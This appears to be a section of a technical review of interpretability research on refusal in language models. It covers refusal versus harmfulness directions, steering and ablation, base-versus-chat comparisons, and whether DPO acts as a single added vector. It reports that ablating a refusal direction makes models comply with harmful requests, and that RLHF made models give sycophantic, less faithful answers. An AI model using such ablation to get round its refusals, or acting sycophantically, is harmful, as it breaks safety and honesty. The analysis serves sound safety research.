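| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
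|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness column is strong evidence, because a vector that merely promoted the vocabulary of refusal would be unlikely to turn "No" into "Certainly". The refusal column is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues interpret the unchanged answer about the cake as a sign that the model's judgement of harm had not changed, but a push towards the word "No" could hide such a change. The answer about the bomb is more informative. The refusal vector changed it from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a vector that represented harm should have left "Certainly" in place.

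In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, so the refusal direction may not have produced a refusal at all. The authors replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words that the model has learned to use in refusals. They expected a mixture of real refusals and answers like "No" if the prompt didn't prescribe the two possible answers. Replacing "Certainly" and "No" with neutral labels, such as two letters assigned at random, would help distinguish a change of judgement from a preference for a word.

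*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a similar experiment with reasoning models, in which the refusals are easier to recognise. When the models had to classify a request, steering them away from compliance made them reply "I cannot assist", while steering them to perceive less harm made them answer that the request was safe. This supports the distinction, although the comparison is uneven, because one vector pushed the models towards refusal and the other away from recognising harm.

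### How far apart are they?

The cosine of 0.1 is between vectors taken from different tokens, so some of the angle may come from the token positions rather than the concepts. Chua, Wu and colleagues (*HARC*, 2026) measured the angle between the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated in layers 20 to 28, so a vector taken from the middle of that network could be hard to classify as refusal or harm recognition.

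They also computed both directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. They ablated the refusal direction to get harmful replies, then subtracted the activations on those replies from the activations on refusals of the same prompts. This gave a refusal direction with the harmfulness of the request held constant. For the harm direction, they subtracted the activations on benign replies from those on the harmful replies. At layer 27, each direction was similar to the one computed from the prompt, and the harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. The same structure appeared in five model families.

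The right angle is slightly misleading because the harmful replies have opposite signs in the two subtractions. If benign replies, harmful replies and refusals were the corners of an equilateral triangle, the two differences would have a cosine of −0.5, so a cosine of 0 is not quite what one would expect from unrelated directions. The resemblance between prompt and reply is better evidence that each direction represents something stable.

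A low cosine between two directions can also occur by chance at the token just before the reply. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that activations at that token vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, in four models whose activations have thousands of entries. The study compared the refusal direction with one for moral judgement, computed from activations just before the model approves or disapproves of something. The cosine was 0.10 in OLMo-3 7B, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation. However, two random directions in 15 dimensions have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10 about 30% of the time.

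Interventions on the same model are more convincing. Ablating OLMo-3's refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to 0% and left its moral judgement almost unchanged (scores of 0.73 and 0.75). Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests, starting with one harm direction and adding further directions related to morality. Adding directions increased the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what the harm direction alone achieved. In OLMo-3, refusal therefore seems to depend on harm but not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. Refusal in Llama-3.1 8B responded to broader moral content, so this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

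### Registering harm and answering anyway

If refusal is a separate step, a model can register harm and still answer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models did this with some harmful prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' behaviour changed, but the activations at the last instruction token still marked the instructions as harmful.

This makes the harm signal useful for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a prompt by the group its activation falls into at that token. On harmful requests reworded to sound persuasive, the detector for Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated detector. They call the signal the model's "internal belief" about harm, but that term overstates what they measured, which is a position between two clusters. The steering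 results show that the direction affects the model's judgements, which the detector's accuracy alone would not show.

The language of a request can also affect whether a model refuses when it recognises harm. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models in 18 languages. In some languages with less training data, the models often answered harmful requests, even though linear probes still separated these from matched harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.85. The probes used the last template token, so harm can remain readable at the position that Zhao and colleagues associate with refusal. The two tokens may differ in which signal dominates.

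A similar gap exists for unanswerable questions. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* studied models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and found that one direction separated answerable questions from impossible ones, such as asking for the cotangent of −540°. The models often answered the impossible questions anyway.

### Images on the refusal direction

The refusal direction can also pick up properties unrelated to harm or refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) studied models that take images as well as text. In these models, a vision network turns each image into a series of vectors, which the language model processes like text tokens. The researchers computed a refusal direction from text prompts alone, at the last token before the reply, then asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images.

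In Gemma 3 4B, safe and unsafe images both projected strongly onto the refusal direction, but the model almost never refused to caption a safe image. A large projection therefore doesn't imply a refusal, at least when the input differs from the prompts used to find the direction.

The projection of an image's activation can be written as $m + s$, where $m$ is common to all images and $s$ depends on what the image shows. If $m$ is large, a harmless landscape can have a higher projection than a harmful text request. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the common part by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no recognisable content. After they subtracted this average from every image's activation, unsafe images moved towards the refused text prompts and safe images towards the accepted ones.

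They then steered the model by adding more of the refusal vector, but only when the projection was positive. The table gives refusal rates for safe images, then for unsafe ones.

| Model | No steering | Steering without centring | Steering with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0%, 18.2% | 4.0%, 26.4% | 1.3%, 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1%, 0.2% | 99.2%, 97.1% | 7.3%, 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5%, 11.2% | 63.9%, 72.8% | 10.3%, 70.4% |

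A test on unsafe images alone would have made the uncentred method look excellent in Molmo2, because the model was refusing nearly everything. Marshall and colleagues' correction for text prompts is likewise based on the idea that the neutral value of a projection is not zero. The image results show that the neutral value also changes with the kind of input.

After centring, Molmo2 and InternVL still refused 7% to 10% of safe images, and another model, Qwen3.5 9B, lost 12.6 percentage points on a test of questions about images when steered in this way. D'Incà and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting an average can correct only a constant shift. If images also changed how harm is represented, the text direction would remain a poor fit after centring.

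### Neutral instructions that lower refusal

Text unrelated to harm can also affect refusal. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request makes models of various types and sizes less likely to refuse it. In Qwen3 1.7B, it compares subspaces built from difference-in-means vectors for refusal, harm and instructions. The subspaces share some information, but each also contains information of its own, and the mix varies by layer. A projection on one of them can therefore depend partly on how many instructions the prompt contains.

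Steering confirmed that the extra instructions matter. A vector computed from prompts without them did not restore refusal when they were present, so a direction that is enough to produce refusal in one context may not be enough in another. Vectors related to instructions but not to refusal did restore it. The neutral instructions may compete with refusal, and these vectors may reduce that competition. But Winninger found that removing even random directions changed refusal substantially in the same small model, so this result should be compared with the effect of random vectors that disrupt the model equally.

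### What a high projection measures

The average projection on a refusal direction is a poor measure of how aligned a model is. Suppose two models both refuse whenever the projection exceeds 3. The first has projections of 1 on harmless requests and 4 on harmful ones, so it refuses only the harmful ones. The second has projections of 6 and 7, so it refuses everything and is useless. The second model has the higher average, even though its projections separate harmful from harmless requests less well.

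Comparing real models is harder still, because each has its own direction, scale and threshold. A large projection could come from an image or from harmless wording that sounds dangerous, and a small one could come from a model that recognises harm but doesn't refuse. Researchers could instead report the projections for all four kinds of prompt, measured from harmless inputs in the same format, along with how often each model refuses. Measuring harm recognition and refusal separately would also help locate a failure. If a model answers a harmful request even though its harm signal is strong, training that connects this signal to refusal may be more useful than more examples of harmful requests.

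## Was the direction there before alignment training?

Alignment training could give a model its refusal direction in three ways. It could create a direction that has no counterpart in the base model. It could strengthen a direction that the base model already uses to refuse, though less often. Or it could connect refusal to a direction that the base model uses for something else, such as recognising harm. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers take the direction from a chat model and test it in the base model.

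| Result in the base model | Creation | Strengthening | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts have different projections on the chat model's direction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding the direction causes refusals | No | Yes | No |
| Removing the direction stops refusals | No | Yes | No |

These are the clean cases, and a real model can fall between them.

### Base models that refuse

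In an appendix to their refusal paper, Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model and computed the cosine between each activation at the last token and the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the base and chat models. They inferred that training repurposes an existing representation. The result is good evidence that training didn't create the direction in those four models, but it doesn't show that a base model uses the direction to refuse, because a base model that only represented harm would give the same result.

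Arditi and colleagues also assumed that base models don't refuse harmful requests. Experiments later in 2024, which Du and colleagues went on to extend, showed that they do. Three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the matching chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. Some refusals are to be expected because a base model continues a text in a likely way, and an assistant asked to help with a crime is quite likely to say no. The exact rates mean little, since small changes to the format can alter them considerably.

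The same researchers then computed one difference-in-means vector from each base model and one from its chat version, and applied both to the base model. Adding either vector made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests and also made them refuse harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating either direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. Those two base models therefore already used the chat model's direction to refuse, which supports the view that alignment training strengthens an existing direction.

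### ChatGPT's replies in the pretraining data

Both models are newer than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Its refusals soon spread across the web, so a model pretrained later may have learned to refuse by reading them. The direction would then come indirectly from ChatGPT's alignment training.

Refusals can get into pretraining in ways other than copied replies. Alibaba included instruction-following data in the pretraining of Qwen2 and earlier Qwen models, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which may have removed many examples of people complying with harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a pretraining dataset designed to teach refusal, made by turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. A base model pretrained on such data has already had some alignment training.

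The third model in the 2024 experiments, LLaMA 1 7B, is a cleaner test because Meta collected all of its web text before ChatGPT's release. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, a chat model built from it, gave long, moralising ones. Adding a vector from either model made LLaMA 1 refuse more. With its own vector, it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Ablating either model's direction hardly changed how often LLaMA 1 refused. Vicuna stopped refusing when its own direction was ablated, but not when LLaMA 1's was.

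In this pair, the direction was sufficient for refusal before training but became necessary only afterwards. None of the three accounts fits this result neatly. LLaMA 1 also wrote poor replies in general, sometimes just repeating the instruction, so its limited ability may matter more than its age.

One of the researchers later checked Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data also predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format. When the prompt began with Vicuna's standard description of a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though in many of these refusals it again said it was unable to help. Without a matching rate for harmless requests, it is hard to tell whether the model was responding to harm. Still, a model can learn to refuse without seeing ChatGPT's replies. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is common on the internet, usually from people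 who don't know the answer. Refusing on ethical grounds, in the style of a chat model, may depend much more on having those replies in the pretraining data.

### Truth directions mostly stay put

The truthfulness probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) read information that comes from pretraining. When Llama-3.1 8B had random weights, four kinds of probe trained on its activations told true statements about animals from false ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, close to guessing. With the pretrained weights, all four scored 1.0.

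Du and colleagues found a high cosine between the truthfulness directions before and after training, and they also tested probes trained on one model on another model's activations. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the Llama-3.1 8B base model was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate on the chat model's activations than the chat model's own probe, and on some sets it was more accurate. Steering vectors also transferred. The base model's vector and the chat model's own vector differed in their effect on the chat model by at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means that the vector completely reverses the model's answers of "TRUE" and "FALSE".

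These tests used plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Results differ for sycophantic lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a model answered a science question, then switched to the answer preferred by a user who claimed to be an expert. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Post-training thus seems to have made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, while leaving the direction for plain statements largely unchanged. The base models' scores were not good either, so part of this difference existed before post-training.

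A model can also keep its representation of truth but stop acting on it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims matched the information it had received, using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for perfect association. RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction lowered this from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same facts deteriorated much less. Those answers are only an indirect measure of what the activations represent, but they suggest that the model still had the facts and reported them less faithfully.

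### Refusal directions transfer one way

Du and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusal. In the Llama family, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the two trained models. They then tested whether the base model's direction could control refusal in the chat model. The table gives the share of requests that each chat model refused.

| Chat model | Harmful, no edit | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
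|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that refusal vectors from the chat model transfer to the base model, but those from the base model transfer poorly to the chat model. They found the opposite pattern for factual knowledge. Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the trained model, while those copied from the trained model to the base model often failed.

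Qwen fits poorly with their conclusion, because removing the base direction stopped most of the chat model's refusals. It was also the only family in which the base and chat models received requests in the same format. In Llama, the format differed, and the selected base direction came from the fourth-last token of the prompt, while the chat direction came from the last. The low cosine similarity between the two directions may therefore be partly due to the different tokens rather than to training.

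The Llama base direction also had little effect in the base model itself, which refused 21% of harmful requests before the direction was removed and 17% after. A direction this weak in the model it came from is unlikely to work in another model, whatever training changed.

Researchers outside Meta trained the fine-tuned Llama model separately from Meta's chat model, but from the same base model. Removing the fine-tuned model's refusal direction from Meta's chat model cut refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the chat model refuse 98% of harmless requests. The two models' refusal directions were therefore partly interchangeable. Both training programmes may have built on the same structure in the base model, or they may just have used similar refusals as examples.

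### Why the measurements disagree

The projections suggest that the direction existed before training, while the cosines and the failed transfers suggest that it didn't. All of these results can hold at once. Suppose that activations have two entries, and that the base model and the chat model both refuse whenever the first entry exceeds 2. Activations on harmless requests average (0, 0) in both models. Activations on harmful requests average (1, 3) in the base model and (5, 0) in the chat model. The second entry might encode something about the topic that the chat model no longer encodes at this token.

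Suppose the chat model's difference-in-means vector is (5, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0), and the base model's vector is (1, 3). Suppose also that in the base model, harmful requests have an average projection of 1 on the chat model's direction and harmless ones 0. The projections then differ, as Arditi and colleagues found, even though the two vectors have a cosine of only 0.32.

Adding the chat model's vector to a harmless activation in the base model gives (5, 0), and the base model refuses. Some harmful requests will have a first entry above 2 in the base model even without the added vector, and setting that entry to zero stops those refusals too. Adding the base model's vector, (1, 3), to a harmless activation in the chat model leaves the first entry at 1, below the threshold. Removing the component along (1, 3) from (5, 0) leaves (4.5, −1.5), so the chat model still refuses.

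The example reproduces the whole pattern, although training only pushed harmful requests past the threshold for refusal, without creating a new direction or changing the refusal rule. A low cosine and a failed transfer from base to chat are therefore weak evidence that training created the direction. They show that difference-in-means returned different vectors, which can happen because the base model's vector contains other differences between the prompts. Successful transfer from chat to base is much stronger evidence that training strengthened an existing direction.

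Even for reading a property, the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to transfer. A probe with weights (1, 3) would score the chat model's harmful requests at 5 and its harmless ones at 0, which is a perfect separation. Ying and colleagues use a version of the cosine that takes account of how activations vary. For two probe directions $a$ and $b$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations on which one tests them, it is:

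$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

Among Ying and colleagues' truth probes, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe for one kind of truth worked on another, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. Neither cosine measures whether a vector can steer the model. The two vectors in the example have a weighted cosine of 1 if the chat model's activations vary only in the first entry, but the base model's vector still fails to control the chat model.

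### From one checkpoint to the next

A more direct approach is to follow one model through its training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its difference-in-means direction had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every prompt, and ablation reduced its refusals. Ablation was more effective after the later stages, but from fine-tuning onwards the direction stayed closely aligned with the final model's. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that, in four model families, refusal vectors from the fine-tuned checkpoint kept working after all but one of the later training methods it tested.

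The OLMo result suggests that fine-tuning created the direction, but ablation can't reveal much in a model that almost never refuses. Adding the final direction to the base model's activations would test whether fine-tuning strengthened an existing direction, and measuring the base model's projections on it would test whether fine-tuning reused one.

Labunets also asked how refusal training could produce such a direction. In the finished chat model, a small training step that made the first word of a refusal more likely moved the activations at a middle layer along the refusal direction, on average. A step towards random English words or a harmful reply moved them the opposite way. Labunets takes this as evidence that such steps built the direction. However, the finished model already uses that direction to refuse, so making a refusal more likely would probably push activations along it however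 the direction arose. The same measurement in the base model would be more informative.

A second experiment gives better evidence that training shapes the direction. Labunets taught the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different words that began the refusals from one to 16 across runs. Labunets then compared the first checkpoint from each run that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the differences between refused and ordinary prompts spread over more directions, and ablating a single vector stopped fewer refusals. Refusal may therefore be concentrated in one direction partly because chat models learn to begin most refusals with the same few words.

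If training merely connected refusal to a direction the base model already had, different training methods should all use that direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this by training base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on replies that reason about safety first, and ORPO, a form of preference training. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. Directions computed from resampled prompts mostly had cosines above 0.9 with each other, so noise doesn't explain the differences.

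The directions in the reasoning-trained models differed the most, perhaps partly because these models often begin with a chain of thought whether or not the request is harmful. The activation just before the reply then precedes reasoning rather than a refusal. ORPO also used a different number of prompts from the other methods. Even so, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 in Gemma's later layers, far above chance, which suggests that each method altered a common starting point.

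Claims that training created something new also depend on the tool. One popular tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each of its features has one vector for the base model and one for the chat model. If the base vector has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that most such features in a standard crosscoder may not be unique to the chat model. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty can erase a base vector that the base model does use, or the crosscoder can use other features to represent the same information in the base model.

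The opposite mistake is also possible, because base models can differ in ways that don't show in their early behaviour. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes six models that differ only in the data used in the last part of pretraining. They refused harmful requests at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, but their refusal rates diverged after the same DPO training. The model trained on safety-related text refused most consistently.

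## Is the whole change made by preference training close to a single direction?

Refusal is only one of the behaviours that preference training changes. A more ambitious claim is that this training moves a model's activations mainly along one direction, whatever the prompt. The idea has roots in two papers from 2024. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues found that DPO makes a model less toxic by shifting the residual stream to bypass the model's toxic capabilities, without removing them. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* describes how to train a single steering vector on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with an objective like DPO's.

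DPO shifts activations, and a vector can be trained with DPO's objective, so DPO itself may amount to adding a vector. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this in *D-STEER*. They use algebra and measurements to argue that DPO adds nearly the same vector to the final hidden state for every prompt, so adding that vector to the base model imitates the training and subtracting it from the trained model undoes it. They conclude that DPO changes how a model behaves but not what it believes.

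### The gap between two next tokens

The unembedding matrix contains one output vector $e_y$ for each token $y$. If $h$ is the final hidden state, the token's logit is $h \cdot e_y$ and its log-probability is:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = h \cdot e_y - \log \sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot e_{y'})$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the last term is the same for every token. It cancels when we subtract the log-probability of a rejected token $y_l$ from that of a preferred token $y_w$:

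$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = h \cdot (e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}) = h \cdot v$$

Suppose $h$ is (2, 1), the output vector for "Sorry" is (1, 0) and the one for "Sure" is (0, 1). The logits are then 2 and 1, a gap of 1. This makes "Sorry" about 2.7 times as likely as "Sure", whatever the logits of the other tokens. Here $v$ is (1, −1), and adding it to $h$ gives (3, 0), which widens the gap to 3.

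For this one comparison, the DPO loss depends on $h$ only through $h \cdot v$. If $c$ is the same gap in the frozen starting model, the loss and its gradient are:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta (h \cdot v - c)\right), \qquad \nabla_h L = -\beta\, \sigma\left(-\beta (h \cdot v - c)\right) v$$

The coefficient of $v$ varies with the prompt but is always negative, so moving $h$ along $v$ always lowers the loss fastest. This algebra is correct, and *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) works through it in full, but adds that it does not imply a common direction across different token pairs.

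### From one pair of tokens to a whole dataset

In a real dataset, the pair of preferred and rejected words changes with nearly every example. It might be "Sorry" and "Sure" in one example and "Paris" and "Lyon" in another. If the output vectors for these four words are all perpendicular to each other, the differences between the two pairs are perpendicular as well. Raina and colleagues partly acknowledge this by saying that the combined update is low-rank if the differences cluster around a few attributes such as helpfulness and honesty.

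In one experiment, they computed the gradient at a grid of points around a hidden state and found that its direction was essentially constant. This doesn't test this condition, because the formula guarantees a constant direction for any fixed pair of tokens. A test would have to compare the directions for different pairs.

The identity also covers only one token of each reply. Two replies to the same prompt have the same hidden state up to the point where they first differ. After that, each token has its own context, its own hidden state and its own sum over the vocabulary, so nothing cancels. If two 200-token replies differ from the first word, the identity applies to that word and to none of the other 199 tokens in either reply. For one of those later tokens, the gradient of the log-probability is:

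$$\nabla_h \log \pi(y) = e_y - \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\, e_{y'}$$

This is the token's output vector minus the average output vector, weighted by the model's own predictions. It changes at every position.

A further gap lies between hidden states and weights. DPO doesn't move hidden states directly. It changes weights, and the new weights alter the hidden states for every prompt. Suppose the last step before the final hidden state is a matrix that turns an input $u$ into $h = Wu$. If training example $i$ has input $u_i$ and calls for a push along $g_i$, one gradient step adds a multiple of $g_i u_i^\top$ to $W$. After one step on each of several examples, the hidden state for a prompt with input $u$ has moved by approximately

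$$\Delta h(u) = \eta \sum_i (u_i \cdot u)\, g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Consider two training examples with perpendicular pushes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let $\eta$ be 1. If their inputs are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), each prompt moves only along its own push, and the shifts are perpendicular. If the inputs are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which point in roughly the same direction, the first prompt moves by (10, 8) and the second by (8, 10). These shifts have a cosine of 0.98, although the two examples called for perpendicular changes.

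Real models are probably closer to the second case. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies showing that a pretrained model's hidden states share a mean and a few dominant directions. Training could therefore produce nearly parallel shifts even if the preferences in the data had no direction in common.

### Parallel shifts and a constant offset

Raina and colleagues trained a Llama-2 7B base model with DPO on two public collections of human preferences. They measured how training shifted the model's final hidden states on held-out prompts. They averaged these shifts into one vector, $v^\star$, and computed the cosine between each shift and $v^\star$. Most of the cosines were between 0.92 and 0.96.

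Raina and colleagues also arranged the shifts as the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values. These measure how much of the shifts, taken together, lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, both in this model and in a smaller Mistral model, so they call the update effectively rank-one.

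A constant offset is enough to produce both results. Suppose every shift is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and some noise of length 0.36, which is perpendicular to the shared vector and points in a different direction for each prompt. With many prompts, the noise averages out, and each shift's cosine with the mean is:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.36^2}} \approx 0.94$$

With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 entries per activation, the second singular value would be about 2% of the first. The shared vector in this calculation could represent preferences, but it could also represent a new tone of voice or a side effect that fine-tuning on any text would produce.

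The singular values give this result because Raina and colleagues did not subtract the mean shift first. If half the shifts are (10, 1) and half are (10, −1), the second singular value is a tenth of the first, even though the shifts differ between prompts only in the second entry. Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the second direction then accounts for all the variation.

The published figures are also consistent with a good deal of other change. At a cosine of 0.94, the part of a shift outside the shared direction has about 13% of the squared length of the part along it. If no other singular value is more than a tenth of the first, no other single direction can account for more than 1%, so the remainder must be spread over at least a dozen directions. A small component can have a large effect on behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that a component with 15% of a vector's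 squared length produced 96% of its effect on answer letters.

A constant offset can still have selective effects. Suppose a base model refuses when an activation's projection onto some direction exceeds 3, and the projection is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Adding 2 to every projection raises these to 4 and 2, so the model now refuses only the harmful requests, using a distinction it already represented. A large shared shift can therefore change behaviour, but its size doesn't show which behaviours it changes.

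### Adding and subtracting the vector

To find out what the shift does, Raina and colleagues added multiples of a vector to the base model's hidden states. Up to a moderate strength, another language model rated the replies as better aligned, and a toxicity detector gave them better scores. At higher strengths, the replies became less relevant to the original request. When they subtracted multiples of $v^\star$ from the trained model's hidden states, every measure of alignment got worse, and at full strength the model behaved almost like the base model.

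The subtraction result largely follows from the high cosines, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. If a shift consists of a shared vector of length 1 and a remainder of length 0.36, subtracting the shared vector removes almost 90% of its squared length. Only the unembedding comes after the final hidden state, so restoring most of that state restores most of the output.

Adding the vector could be more informative, but Raina and colleagues use $v$ for two different things. They describe the vector they add as a difference between two tokens' output vectors, and the one they subtract as an average over the dataset. Their argument holds only if these have the same direction, but they don't report the cosine similarity between them.

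They also report no control direction, and subtracting a random vector of equal length might make the trained model worse too. A better control than a random vector would be the mean shift from some other kind of training, which could show whether a large shared shift has anything to do with preferences.

### A shared shift that barely affects the ranking

Li and colleagues ran both comparisons, but mostly with a different loss. This loss scores a reply by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to give better replies higher scores. They split the change in each final hidden state into a shared offset and a remainder specific to that position in the text.

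The offset was at least as uniform as the one in *D-STEER*. For each of 900 rejected replies, Li and colleagues averaged the shift over the reply's tokens. In each of the six training runs they measured, these averages had a median cosine similarity above 0.97 with their overall mean. The offsets for preferred and rejected replies had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996 with each other.

However, the offset, the largest direction of change in these runs, was mostly a by-product of training and had little to do with which reply was preferred. Li and colleagues added it to the base model's hidden states in four of the runs and scored the replies again. This lowered the scores of both preferred and rejected replies by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the difference between the two scores by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on average. (A fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.) A preference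 loss depends only on such differences, so it does little to prevent a shift that moves both scores together.

The offset did have an effect of its own. When Li and colleagues added it to every position in a base model that had had no preference training, the model repeated a single token on every held-out prompt. For Llama-2, the token was the meaningless fragment "textt". Random vectors of the same length did not do this. The offset therefore passes a control that *D-STEER* lacks, but it breaks the model's output rather than aligning the model. With this loss, 14 of the 17 base models in the study broke down within six times the standard amount of training.

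Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on example answers, without any ranking of replies. That model also developed an offset that was almost identical for preferred and rejected replies, with a cosine of 0.99. Fine-tuning in general seems to produce a large shared shift, so finding one after DPO is weak evidence about preferences.

On the same data, ordinary DPO produced an offset of length 14, compared with 84 for the per-token loss. Its output didn't break down, and a public reward model preferred its replies to the base model's on 68% of prompts. The offset may therefore matter less, or do something more useful, in a normal DPO run. Raina and colleagues also trained with $\beta$ set to 1, ten times the value that Li and colleagues treat as usual. A higher $\beta$ makes the loss level off sooner, so their model may have changed relatively little, and a small change is more likely to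 look simple.

### Why another study found a rising rank

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, report a result that seems to contradict *D-STEER*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One version used supervised fine-tuning and another used DPO. At each layer, they fitted a formula that predicts the activation after training from the activation $x$ before it:

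$$x_{\mathrm{after}} \approx Wx + b, \qquad \text{so the shift is} \quad (W - I)x + b$$

Here $W$ is a matrix, $b$ a constant vector and $I$ the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. They computed the singular values of $W - I$, from the largest, $\sigma_1$, to the smallest, $\sigma_n$. The effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ of them account for a chosen share $\tau$ of the squared total:

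$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2)$$

After supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. After DPO, the effective rank kept rising up to the last layer. By contrast, Raina and colleagues found that the DPO update was closest to rank one in the upper layers.

The two studies measured different parts of the shift. Pan and colleagues fitted $b$ but analysed only $W - I$. If training added the same vector to every activation, $W - I$ would be zero, so its rank would not reflect the change. That same vector would dominate every cosine and singular value in *D-STEER*.

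Both results can therefore hold for one model. Suppose activations have three entries, each either 1 or −1, and training multiplies them all by 1.3 and then adds (10, 0, 0). Every shift has a cosine above 0.99 with the mean shift, so the change looks one-dimensional by the measure in *D-STEER*. But $W - I$ has three equal singular values of 0.3, so it has full rank.

Neither measure is a good summary on its own. The uncentred singular values can hide everything that depends on the prompt. The rank of $W - I$ leaves out the constant part and counts all input directions equally, including those in which real activations hardly vary. Fitting $W$ without further assumptions requires more than 4,096 prompts for a model of this size, and noise in the fit can add spurious components. The experiments also differ in setup, since Pan and colleagues trained a finished chat model on one narrow goal,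 while Raina and colleagues trained a base model on general preference data.

Pan and colleagues also found that the largest component of $W - I$ predicted refusal accurately in the later layers, while some smaller ones seemed to respond to particular jailbreak tricks. For one example prompt, the words that contributed most to the second component at layer 14 were "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and this component slightly reduced the main refusal component at layer 25. These interpretations come from a single handcrafted prompt, so they are only suggestive. But if they are right, even training a model to refuse more jailbreaks changes several things at once.

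### What a single added vector can achieve

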